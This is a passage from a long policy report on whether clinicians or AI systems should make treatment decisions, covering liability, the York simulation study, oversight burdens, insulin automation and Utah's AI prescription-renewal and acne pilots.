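Parsons and Rodman also argue that guidelines and trials reflect the people researchers studied, while many patients have several illnesses, difficult social circumstances or goals that a trial did not measure. Good medicine for such a patient often means departing from the technically correct answer. A recommender that works from the electronic record has the same weakness. It might propose insulin for a man whose eyesight is too poor to set the dose on the pen, if nobody has recorded his eyesight. A clinician can notice the problem by watching him try to set the dose.

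Filling in missing facts is only part of the clinician's task. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, set out four duties that doctors have when they share a decision with a patient:

- understand how the patient's condition and circumstances bear on the need for treatment
- rely on sources of evidence that they have reason to trust
- understand the benefits, the risks and the trade-offs between them
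- explain all this clearly and invite the patient to discuss it

An opaque system can interfere with each of these. A doctor who can't tell why the sepsis recommender suggests more fluid can't explain the reason to the patient's family and has to ask them for blind trust. Gundersen and Bærøe regard this as another form of paternalism.

The argument from missing information may weaken over time, because hospitals can record more. A chatbot that interviews patients before they see a doctor could ask about their eyesight or fear of surgery, which a clinician with ten minutes may forget to do. The argument also supports departing from the AI's advice only when the doctor knows something relevant that the system lacks. Experiments can test whether clinicians correct the AI's errors in practice.

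Omeljančiuk and colleagues, who support the clinician's role, write that clinicians have a professional responsibility to use a tool that demonstrably reduces errors unless they can justify declining it. The clinician must still judge, they write, whether an output that is accurate across a population applies to the individual patient.

### Someone to answer for the outcome

Parsons and Rodman define the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows". They say the clinician must still reason about the decision and have a stake in its outcome, so a doctor who clicks "accept" without thinking doesn't qualify. They believe a person who must answer for a result weighs the options differently from a system with no stake in it. A doctor who expects to see the patient again will also consider which choices would preserve the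 relationship if things went badly.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues make a more philosophical version of the argument. A moral agent, in the account they take from Pellegrino, understands moral norms, acts consciously and assumes responsibility, and they hold that AI does none of these. They divide clinical responsibility into three kinds:

- epistemic responsibility, for how a clinician applies knowledge to a particular person
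- relational responsibility, for responding to someone who is suffering
- phronetic responsibility, for the practical wisdom to judge what should be done

They derive from this a standard called "meaningful human control", which is stricter than having a person check the AI's outputs. It has five requirements: clinical judgement comes first, nobody forces automation on clinicians, outputs are traceable and explainable, patients know about the AI's role, and clinicians keep their authority.

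Even if AI can't be a moral agent, it doesn't follow that a clinician must approve every decision. A hospital could answer for a self-adjusting insulin pump as it does for other equipment, by choosing it carefully, compensating patients it harms and withdrawing it if it fails. To rule this out, defenders of clinician approval also need to argue that whoever answers for a decision must have considered the particular patient. This requirement seems reasonable for a choice between surgery and months of physiotherapy, but much less so for a small change in dose. The American College of Physicians' exception for simple, low-risk decisions fits this distinction.

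A personal stake may not always improve decisions either. Doctors who fear blame sometimes practise defensive medicine, choosing the treatment easiest to justify afterwards rather than the one they think best.

### How far the law backs this view

Italy comes closest to putting this view into law. Di Palma and colleagues explain that the country's Law 132 of 2025 leaves decisions with medical professionals and recognises patients' right to information about the use of AI in their care.

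The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems but says less about who makes each treatment decision. Article 14 covers design, so developers have to build these systems in a way that lets people oversee them. Article 26 covers the organisations that use them. As Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a technology company's blog post, summarises it, a hospital must:

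- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months
- report serious incidents immediately to the provider and the authorities

A hospital could arguably meet these duties by having a doctor watch a pump that changes doses without anyone approving each one. The duties also do not apply yet, because an amendment moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

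European data protection law distinguishes decisions based solely on automated processing from those in which a person takes part. Lawton and colleagues note that, according to the UK's Information Commissioner, a decision still counts as "solely automated" if a clinician merely rubber-stamps the AI's recommendation. A signature alone is therefore not enough, which matches Parsons and Rodman's condition that the clinician must still reason.

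The United States has no coordinated national approach to assigning responsibility when AI contributes to harm, according to *AI liability* in Becker's Hospital Review. The article also cites a World Health Organization survey in which only four countries in the organization's European region had liability standards for AI errors.

### The clinician as a "liability sink"

A clinician who has the final say is also likely to take the blame if a patient is harmed. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan, Porter and colleagues (2024) compare the clinician to a heat sink, the metal part that draws heat away from a computer chip, because the clinician draws liability away from the developers and managers whose earlier choices contributed to the harm.

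The doctor treating the woman with sepsis could be in this position. If the doctor gives the extra litre and it overloads her heart, the doctor is the one who prescribed it. If the doctor withholds it and she dies, a lawyer can ask why the doctor ignored the software. Yet the doctor didn't choose the training data, and the screen may not show that the advice is based on only eight patients.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) gives an example from diagnosis in which the burden is similarly uneven. An AI tool flags a thyroid nodule as highly suspicious, but the doctor thinks it is a harmless cyst. Accepting the output could lead to unnecessary care. Rejecting it requires the doctor to document and justify not doing a biopsy, and could harm the patient if the tool was right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that relying on a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety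 from developers to doctors and does not reliably protect patients.

British law adds to the problem. Lawton and colleagues explain that the UK's product liability rules are based on a 1985 European directive and are difficult to apply to AI. The EU has since reformed its rules, but after Brexit the reforms do not apply in the UK. A clinician who follows a harmful recommendation would therefore have little chance of making the developer share the cost.

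One response is to divide the blame differently. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the association's framework of 13 October 2026 would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A developer who knew that a sepsis model did badly in complicated patients and did not tell the hospital would bear more of the blame than the doctor. But the framework is not binding, so a doctor could not rely on it in court.

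### Six ways to share a decision

Another response is to give clinicians more control. Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation), a project at the University of York, tested six ways of doing this. Lawton and colleagues wanted to find arrangements in which clinicians could reasonably accept liability, rather than ways to free them from it.

| Model | What the AI does | What the clinician does |
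|---|---|---|
| 1. Traditional | Nothing | Talks with the patient and reaches a shared decision |
| 2. Prevalent AI | Recommends a treatment from the electronic record | Talks with the patient, then accepts or replaces the recommendation |
| 3. No recommendation | Highlights useful information, such as risk figures | Talks with the patient and decides |
| 4. Recommendation with information | Highlights information and recommends a treatment | Talks with the patient and decides |
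| 5. Conversational AI for efficiency | Talks with the patient and agrees on a decision | Signs it off, or rejects it and arranges a consultation |
| 6. Conversational AI for quality | Talks with the patient, then passes on the conversation, information and a recommendation | Talks with the patient again, and then decides |

Twenty-one National Health Service clinicians took part, from specialty trainees with two years' experience to consultants. Those in diabetes care decided whether to start a patient on insulin, and those in obstetrics whether to advise a caesarean section. Each held three mock consultations over two hours, with a different patient and model each time. Actors played the patients, except under Model 5, where the clinician read the AI's conversation with the patient.

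There was no working AI behind the screen. The researchers wrote its outputs in advance, a method known as "Wizard of Oz", and displayed them in a copy of a patient record system. This let them control when the advice was wrong. Each specialty had three scenarios:

- The right step was clear, and the AI agreed with clinical guidance.
- The right step was clear, and the AI contradicted the guidance.
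- The right step was uncertain, and the AI offered only one of the reasonable options.

In one obstetric case, for example, the AI recommended a vaginal birth for a patient with a vertical scar from a previous birth at 26 weeks. One participant called the scar a well-established reason to avoid a vaginal birth.

### What clinicians, actors and peers said

Clinicians generally preferred Model 3, in which the AI supplied information but no recommendation. They liked having risk figures that they could show to patients and would otherwise have had to look up. Several felt the recommendations made complicated decisions look simple. One obstetrician objected that the AI had not accounted for the patient's trauma from her last delivery, which is the kind of missing information Parsons and Rodman have in mind. Lawton and colleagues don't say how many clinicians preferred Model 3, and each tried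 only three of the six models, so the preference is a general impression rather than a measured ranking.

Disagreeing with the AI was unpleasant. The doctor whose patient had the vertical scar described second-guessing their own judgement. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, surveyed 929 doctors, and 54% said they would be confident ignoring AI advice they disagreed with. The York participants sounded much less confident when they actually disagreed with the AI.

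Lawton and colleagues worry about "algorithmic deference", in which clinicians follow advice that they think is second-best, perhaps to protect themselves from blame. They cite research in which jurors considered it more reasonable for a doctor to accept even non-standard AI advice than to reject it. But some of their examples are less troubling than they appear. One diabetes doctor felt under pressure to start insulin and would otherwise have continued with lifestyle changes. The AI's advice bewildered another, who lost confidence. Doctors may feel much the same whether the AI is correcting or misleading them. Both of these doctors were seeing the patient for whom the AI's advice agreed with clinical guidance, so the pressure may have pushed them towards better treatment.

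Every clinician said they would be liable if the patient came to harm, though one made an exception for a case where the AI read the notes, made the decision and dealt with the patient without any clinician's input. Model 5 came close to that arrangement, but every clinician who tried it chose to see the patient instead of signing off the AI's decision. If clinicians did the same in real clinics, the model would save less time than its designers intended.

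The actors also held the clinician most responsible, followed by the patient and then the AI. In 41 of 53 consultations, they reported that nobody had told them about the AI. That total appears to include consultations under Model 1, which had no AI, so it overstates how often clinicians failed to mention it. Most actors did not mind, although some wanted to know about AI involvement in decisions as important as starting insulin or having a caesarean.

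Another 27 clinicians then judged the consultations from transcripts, producing 81 reviews. This imitated the *Bolam* test in English negligence law, which compares a doctor's conduct with what a responsible body of medical opinion would accept. The reviewers agreed with the outcome in 73% of reviews and thought colleagues would agree in 81%. The overall quality ratings are harder to use, because the project states that only 10% of consultations fell below expectations and the figures in its chart don't clearly match this.

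The reviewers were less certain than the participants about who should be blamed. When asked who would be responsible for any harm, they named the clinician in 30 of 67 answers. Another 18 answers were classed as "other", including the hospital trust, the need for an investigation, and answers that depended on the type of harm. The outcome of a real negligence case might therefore be more open than the participants feared, although a court could judge differently from people reviewing transcripts.

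A simulation like this can show how clinicians react to deliberately wrong advice without putting anyone at risk, and it can reveal doubts that a survey would miss. It can't show whether patients would do better under one model than another, because no patient actually received insulin or surgery. Participants also faced no real complaints, and clinicians might grow used to disagreeing with the software after months of practice. The peer judgements aren't reported separately for the six models or for good and bad advice, so they offer no evidence that Model 3 led to better decisions.

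### The project's seven recommendations

Lawton and colleagues drew seven recommendations from the results:

1. AI tools should give clinicians information, not recommendations.
2. Governments should revise product liability law before anyone deploys AI that makes recommendations.
3. AI companies should give clinicians the training and information they need to accept responsibility for using a tool.
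4. Nobody should treat AI as a senior colleague whose opinion overrides the clinician's.
5. Clinicians should use informed discretion about telling patients that they used AI.
6. Developers should design tools together with the people who will use them.
7. Tools should provide enough information for clinicians to trust them, without overloading them.

In their first recommendation, Lawton and colleagues accept much of the liability objection. They keep the clinician as the decision-maker but reject Model 2, today's most common arrangement. Hospitals may find it hard to keep information separate from recommendations. If a tool calculates a patient's risk and a hospital protocol requires a drug above a certain risk, the tool in effect recommends the drug. Lawton and colleagues warn hospitals against creating recommenders by accident in this way.

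Supporters of the clinician's role disagree about the fifth recommendation. Omeljančiuk and colleagues require transparency towards patients, and the American College of Physicians favours erring on the side of disclosure. In Italy, leaving disclosure to the clinician's discretion could conflict with the patient's right to information. Di Palma and colleagues propose a workable compromise in which the clinician explains the AI's role whenever its output was a reason to choose, exclude or prioritise a treatment. The clinician would not need to discuss a spelling aid that runs unnoticed.

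The second recommendation deserves some caution because the MPS Foundation funded the research. Developments Today's *AI in Healthcare Raises Liability Concerns* notes that the foundation is linked to the Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of wrongdoing. Doctors would benefit if developers carried more of the liability. The legal problem is still real, and hospitals can reduce it without new legislation. Lawton and colleagues suggest that a hospital buying a recommender could require the company to share the loss when a clinician is held liable for following harmful advice.

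## The case for letting AI take some treatment decisions alone

Lawton and colleagues would keep the final decision with the clinician. Other researchers doubt that a clinician's approval protects patients much when the software is usually right, and some would let AI act alone where a person adds little. Their case is weak for a choice between surgery and physiotherapy, which depends on what the patient wants, but much stronger for repetitive decisions, such as renewing a long-standing prescription for blood pressure tablets.

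### Watching a system that is usually right

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them (Toro-Tobon et al.). *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) warns against relying on this check, because people make mistakes and can't stay watchful all the time.

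Better software can make the problem worse. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a "vigilance decrement", in which clinicians watch a system less closely because it rarely errs, and so miss the few errors it makes. Time pressure and heavy workloads also encourage over-reliance. The agency was writing about diagnosis, but a doctor who approves doses all day has much the same task.

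Suppose a doctor approves 40 AI-drafted renewals a day, at two minutes each, and the system is wrong once in 200 cases. One error then comes up every five working days, after almost seven hours of review. If the doctor notices only half of the errors, the doctor spends more than 13 hours on review for each one caught, which uses up part of the time the AI was supposed to save. Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), warns that assistive AI may place an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians.

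The legal scholar Nicholson Price thinks rushed health systems leave little room for careful oversight, especially where money is short, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). For now, he would give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles, with training and support. In the long term, he wants regulators to evaluate AI systems as independent tools that can work without constant supervision. In a clinic with no doctor, requiring a doctor's approval may leave patients untreated.

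Poor vigilance doesn't by itself show that AI should act alone. Adler-Milstein and colleagues suggest ways to design AI tools that make human vigilance more effective. For example, a hospital could reserve review for the most dangerous drugs, or plant known errors to check that reviewers are paying attention. Experiments such as Sivaraman and colleagues' 2026 study of sepsis decisions can also measure how often doctors catch bad treatment advice.

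### Separate roles for the AI and the doctor

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard University and Eric Topol of Scripps Research would divide the work instead of having a person and an AI do the same task together. Their 2025 editorial is about radiology. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, they think radiologists ignore some good AI suggestions and follow some bad ones because they don't know when to trust the software. They propose three arrangements:

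- The AI goes first, for example by preparing the patient's history, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The department allocates cases by complexity, so that the AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others, and both work on the rest.

Only case allocation lets the AI make a decision alone. For example, an AI system might clear normal chest X-rays and pass abnormal ones to a radiologist. Rajpurkar says current evidence favours neither full automation nor fully shared work. He and Topol want pilots that measure accuracy, efficiency and results for patients.

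The argument applies only partly to treatment, because the right treatment also depends on the patient's preferences. Prescription renewals are closer to the X-ray case because the patient and a doctor have already chosen the drug. The AI has to judge whether anything has changed enough to reconsider that choice.

### A rule for dividing cases

A hospital that wants to allocate treatment decisions needs a rule. A reasonable one gives a case to the AI when

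*H*(AI) < *H*(clinician) + *R*

*H* is expected harm, meaning the chance of a wrong decision multiplied by the harm it would do. *R* measures the clinician's time in the same units, as the expected harm to other patients who go without those minutes. The numbers below are invented.

| | Routine renewal | Complex case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a wrong decision | 50 points | 100 points |
| AI's chance of a wrong decision | 0.4% | 20% |
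| Clinician's chance of a wrong decision | 0.3% | 5% |
| *H*(AI) | 0.2 | 20 |
| *H*(clinician) | 0.15 | 5 |
| *R*, at 0.1 points a minute | 0.3 (3 minutes) | 2 (20 minutes) |
| *H*(clinician) + *R* | 0.45 | 7 |
| Who decides | AI | Clinician |

The clinician is more accurate in both columns. The routine renewal still goes to the AI, because three minutes of a doctor's time are worth more than the small gain in accuracy. This holds only if the saved time helps someone. If the clinic uses it to employ fewer doctors, other patients gain nothing, and *R* may be close to zero. The renewal goes back to the clinician once *R* falls below 0.05 points, the value of half a minute of a doctor's time at the rate in the table.

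The estimate of the clinician's error rate also has to be realistic. A doctor who approves almost everything the AI drafts will make nearly the same errors as the AI, so the hospital pays for a review that adds little safety.

### When the system can't tell which cases are complex

The rule assumes that someone knows which column a case belongs in. If the AI sorts the cases itself, a complex case that it mistakes for a routine one appears to carry an expected harm of 0.2 points when the true figure is 20. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive, of which 950 are routine and 50 complex. With the numbers above, the totals are:

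| Arrangement | Routine cases | Complex cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician decides every case | 427.5 | 350 | 777.5 |
| AI passes all 50 complex cases to the clinician | 190 | 350 | 540 |
| AI passes on only 20 of the 50 | 190 | 740 | 930 |
| AI decides every case | 190 | 1,000 | 1,190 |

Dividing the cases works best when the sorting is perfect, but it does worse than using clinicians for everything when the AI recognises only 20 of the complex cases. In this example, the AI has to recognise at least 32 to avoid doing worse. Unnecessary referrals matter much less than missed complex cases. Sending a routine case to the doctor adds 0.25 points, while missing a complex one adds 13, as much as 52 unnecessary referrals.

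*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in "AI judges", models that grade the output of other AI systems. Hospitals are tempted to use them because clinicians can't keep up with the text AI produces. One company's system drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. A judge can send doubtful cases to a clinician, but it can't refer a failure it doesn't recognise. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of unflagged cases.

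A system's own confidence can help determine which decisions it should take alone. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that gives a probability for every option it considers. On the records of 546 past emergency admissions, it diagnosed 86.5% correctly overall and 98.5% correctly in the half where it was most confident, which implies about 75% in the rest. It was confident and wrong in four cases, and the researchers traced each error to a single imaging report. A hospital that let the system act alone above some level of confidence would have let those four errors through. These results concern diagnosis, not treatment, and no patient's care depended on them.

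### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes already use devices that change a drug dose without anyone approving the change. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes. A controller predicts the coming glucose level and adjusts a pump to give more insulin, less or none. In most systems the user still has to announce meals, and a clinician sets the starting values and reviews the data at appointments. If the sensor fails, the pump typically returns to a preset rate and alerts the user. This is Level 3 on Festor and colleagues' scale, in which the AI decides and a person serves as backup.

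The rule explains why automated insulin delivery works. With a glucose reading every five minutes, the system makes 288 decisions a day, too many for anyone to review individually. Each adjustment is small, and the next readings show whether it was wrong, in time for the controller to correct it. Researchers can also measure the result directly. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues assigned 168 people to either an automated system or a sensor and pump without automation. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with the automated system and stayed at 59% without it.

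The example supports automation more than it supports AI, because many of these controllers use formulas that engineers designed, not models learned from patient records. Few other treatments also give such quick feedback. Someone who should have stopped taking a steroid may feel well for months while their bones weaken.

### Plans that wait for a physician

A more cautious design lets the AI do most of the work but gives the patient no advice until a physician releases it. Google tested one with g-AMIE, a version of its medical conversation system. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. The system works in three steps:

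1. It takes the patient's history by text and must not give individual medical advice.
2. It writes a summary with a proposed diagnosis and management plan.
3. A primary care physician reviews the case later, edits the proposals if necessary, and decides what to tell the patient.

The study used 60 simulated scenarios in a randomised, blinded comparison of g-AMIE with two groups, one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and one of primary care physicians. Like g-AMIE, both groups were barred from giving advice and had their cases reviewed by a separate physician. g-AMIE took histories, summarised cases and proposed diagnoses and plans better than either group, and the decisions after review were also better. Reviewing its cases took less time than physicians had spent on full consultations in earlier research.

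Vedadi and colleagues caution that the set-up doesn't match ordinary practice and probably underestimates the clinicians, who don't normally take a history without being allowed to advise. The physician who releases a plan also has to watch a usually reliable system, which is harder without having met the patient. The summary may look complete even if the AI never asked about chest pain. In the York simulation, every clinician offered a similar arrangement chose to see the patient.

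### How Utah's AI renews a prescription

Utah is testing a path from approval of every decision to occasional checks. The state signed an agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, a New York company, and announced the pilot in January 2026. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title. The AI can renew any of 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A renewal goes through these steps:

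1. The patient verifies their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The AI reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. It asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
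4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or escalates the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.
5. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point.

Oversight shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The first phase resembles g-AMIE, and the last is closer to the insulin pump.

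### Results from the first five months

The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

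Another figure, 97%, looks better than it is. It is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two doctors approved, with the second doctor reviewing cases where the first withheld approval. This second review could only raise the figure, because there is no report of a second doctor checking the renewals that the first had approved. Out of 100 requests, the AI recommended about six or seven renewals that the first doctor would not yet have issued, including about two that neither doctor approved.

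A high agreement rate can also hide the most important errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues give a constructed example in which an AI judge and clinicians agree on 90 of 100 notes. If only five notes are unsafe, the judge could miss all five and still reach that level of agreement. Most renewal requests are probably safe, so an AI that approved nearly all of them would agree with doctors most of the time. A better measure would be the share of unsafe requests that the AI escalated.

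The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. But TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, which makes sense if a missed case does far more harm than a false alarm.

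There is little evidence of benefit so far. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed anecdotes about round-the-clock access and support in several languages, but no robust data.

### What the AI doesn't know about the patient

In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the state to suspend the pilot. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, arguing that a renewal requires a doctor to reassess the patient, for example to adjust the dose or look for side effects. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician can work out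 whether the drug caused it.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This answers the board's concern about the first phase, but not about the later phases that the pilot is meant to test.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected but not the kidney tests, blood pressure readings or new diagnoses in a full health record. But the Office points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without this information too. Covering doctors approve queues of requests with little individual review, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they can't see, and pharmacists in most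 states can issue emergency refills from the dispensing history alone. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

The comparison with ordinary practice is fair, since the rule for dividing cases also uses real clinicians as its standard. But the Office concedes that the comparison is not a complete defence, because a pharmacist or emergency doctor can at least talk to the patient face to face. It also concedes that a full record matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

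The Office recommended encouraging patients to share their records or book a free telehealth visit, without requiring either. One of its reasons is that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record matters most. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, even though the Office says in the same memorandum that kidney tests are relevant for it.

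The Office did propose tighter rules for riskier drugs:

- remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, along with other drugs of its class
- ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs before each renewal of certain blood thinners, and send any "yes" to a doctor
- require a doctor's visit at about day 90 for those blood thinners, with current laboratory results on file
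- forbid automatic renewal of short steroid courses

These proposals sort patients better without relying on the AI's confidence, because a fixed rule sends the patient to a doctor even when the AI detects no problem. The state later dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

Delayed renewals also do harm. The Office cites an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to not taking medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals can help only some of these patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting a prescription, including cost. Michelle Mello of Stanford University notes in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* that a renewal appointment is a chance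 to offer preventive care. That chance would be lost if the pilot replaced visits altogether.

### Who pays for a mistake

Defenders of the clinician's role want someone to be accountable for each decision. Under the Utah agreement, a prescription renewal can list as its prescriber a doctor who never dealt with the patient. The state promises not to discipline doctors for being listed this way, but harmed patients can still sue.

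Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance that holds its AI to a physician's standard, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that the company's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the liability clause and lifting the damages limit for renewals, reasoning that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgement.

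If the changes hold, letting an AI decide alone could make liability clearer. Usually a clinician approves the AI's advice, so the company can blame the clinician. Without that approval, the company has fewer people to blame. But this benefit depends on the contract, and a doctor whose name is on the prescription could still be sued over a decision they didn't make.

### Harms too rare for a pilot to show

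About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. This is reassuring only about common harms. If one renewal in 5,000 caused serious harm, and each of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases had one renewal, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no serious harm. In the third phase, a doctor who samples 10% of renewals has a one-in-ten chance of checking any particular dangerous one.

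Doctors' rare errors are hard to count too, so it would be unfair to demand proof that the AI never causes serious harm. But a flaw in one AI system could affect every patient with the same combination of drugs, whereas doctors' mistakes vary from one doctor to another. An outside team that tried to make Doctronic's system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, although the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Tests like this can find a repeated flaw sooner than waiting for patients to be hurt. Updates need the same tests because, as Mello warns, companies may change or extend an approved tool with less scrutiny than it first received.

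### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah went further in October 2026, when Nolla Health, a New York company, began offering prescriptions written without a clinician to patients with mild to moderate acne. The patient scans their face with an app and enters their medical history. The software scores the acne, chooses among eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

| Doctor's review | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
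|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Afterwards, for every prescription | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% |

Nolla's AI has more autonomy than Doctronic's, because no doctor has already chosen the drug. But its mistakes should do less harm, since the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. If Doctronic's drug list still included blood thinners, a hospital that judged risk only by autonomy level would wrongly rate Nolla's AI as riskier. Nolla also met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and the board chose the physician who will oversee the reviews.

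Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two other pilots that the state approved at the same time. August AI will renew existing prescriptions and screen patients for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness will draft pelvic floor exercise plans, which physical therapists will review in the first phase. Both companies need written approval before they reduce human oversight.

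The criticism of Doctronic seems to have influenced August AI's terms. According to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, the company starts with about 148 drugs, sorted by risk, and its pilot has outside evaluation, clearer liability terms and better links to health records.

### Bills and rules on AI prescribing

State and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). These waivers are temporary. Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time, and the company can request only one extension, of up to 12 months.

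The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025, would create a permanent route for AI to prescribe drugs by letting a system count as a practitioner. The state concerned would have to authorise the system, and the FDA would have to approve, clear or authorise it. The bill doesn't set a schedule for doctors' reviews like Utah's.

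Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has called for a licensing framework for AI, TechTarget reports. Rajpurkar and Topol similarly want a clinical certification scheme, because the FDA can assess a product's safety but someone also has to judge how it works within a clinic. Either scheme could license an AI for specific drugs and patients, much as Utah's agreements do, and withdraw the licence if the system missed too many cases that needed a doctor. Texas and Wyoming have programmes similar to Utah's, and Doctronic has spoken to regulators in Arizona, so other states may have to settle these terms before Congress does.

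## Three views on how much staff must understand

Utah's agreements set out which prescriptions an AI system may eventually write alone. In most other settings, a clinician must still accept or reject the AI's advice, and people disagree about how much that clinician must know. Supporters of what can be called the reasons view want clinicians to understand why the system gave a particular piece of advice. Supporters of the performance view think clinicians need to know how well the system did in tests and where it fails. Supporters of the system view doubt that any individual's knowledge can keep patients safe, and would rather improve how hospitals choose, design and monitor the whole arrangement.

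An invented case helps to compare them. A 68-year-old man has atrial fibrillation and needs a drug that reduces blood clotting, to protect him from a stroke. The hospital's software reads his record and recommends apixaban, which is the right choice for 97 out of 100 patients with records like his. But he also takes St John's wort, a herbal remedy for low mood that he buys in a shop, and nobody has recorded it. The remedy makes the body clear apixaban faster, so the drug may not protect him enough. The software lists his age, his kidney function and "no interacting medicines" as the reasons for its advice.

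### Knowing the reasons for the advice

The reasons view rests on an argument about responsibility and consent:

1. Clinicians who answer for a treatment must be able to judge whether it suits the patient in front of them.
2. To judge advice, they have to know the reasons for it, because a reason that holds for most patients may not hold for this one.
3. They also have to give the patient those reasons, so that the patient can agree or refuse.
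4. Clinicians must therefore understand why the system gave this advice.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues warn that when clinicians hand over expertise to algorithms they can't verify, it becomes unclear whether the clinician or the developer is responsible for the result.

How much clinicians need the AI's reasons may also depend on what else they can consult. In *Designing AI tools to advance health equity*, Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2026) call explainability critical for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. A doctor in a well-equipped hospital who doubts the AI's output can order another test or ask a specialist, but a doctor without those options has little to weigh the output against except the explanation. The paper cites research on tools that estimate the risk of a blood clot in the lungs, in which explanations that highlighted a patient's own risk factors helped clinicians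 interpret the result and explain it to the patient.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute. A doctor can also judge the advice by choosing a treatment independently and comparing it with the system's, without knowing how the system reached its answer. A doctor with no tests and no specialist to ask would have difficulty noticing that an explanation is wrong. Susanto and colleagues report that clinicians accept AI results more readily when they find them comprehensible, but greater acceptance helps patients only when the results are right.

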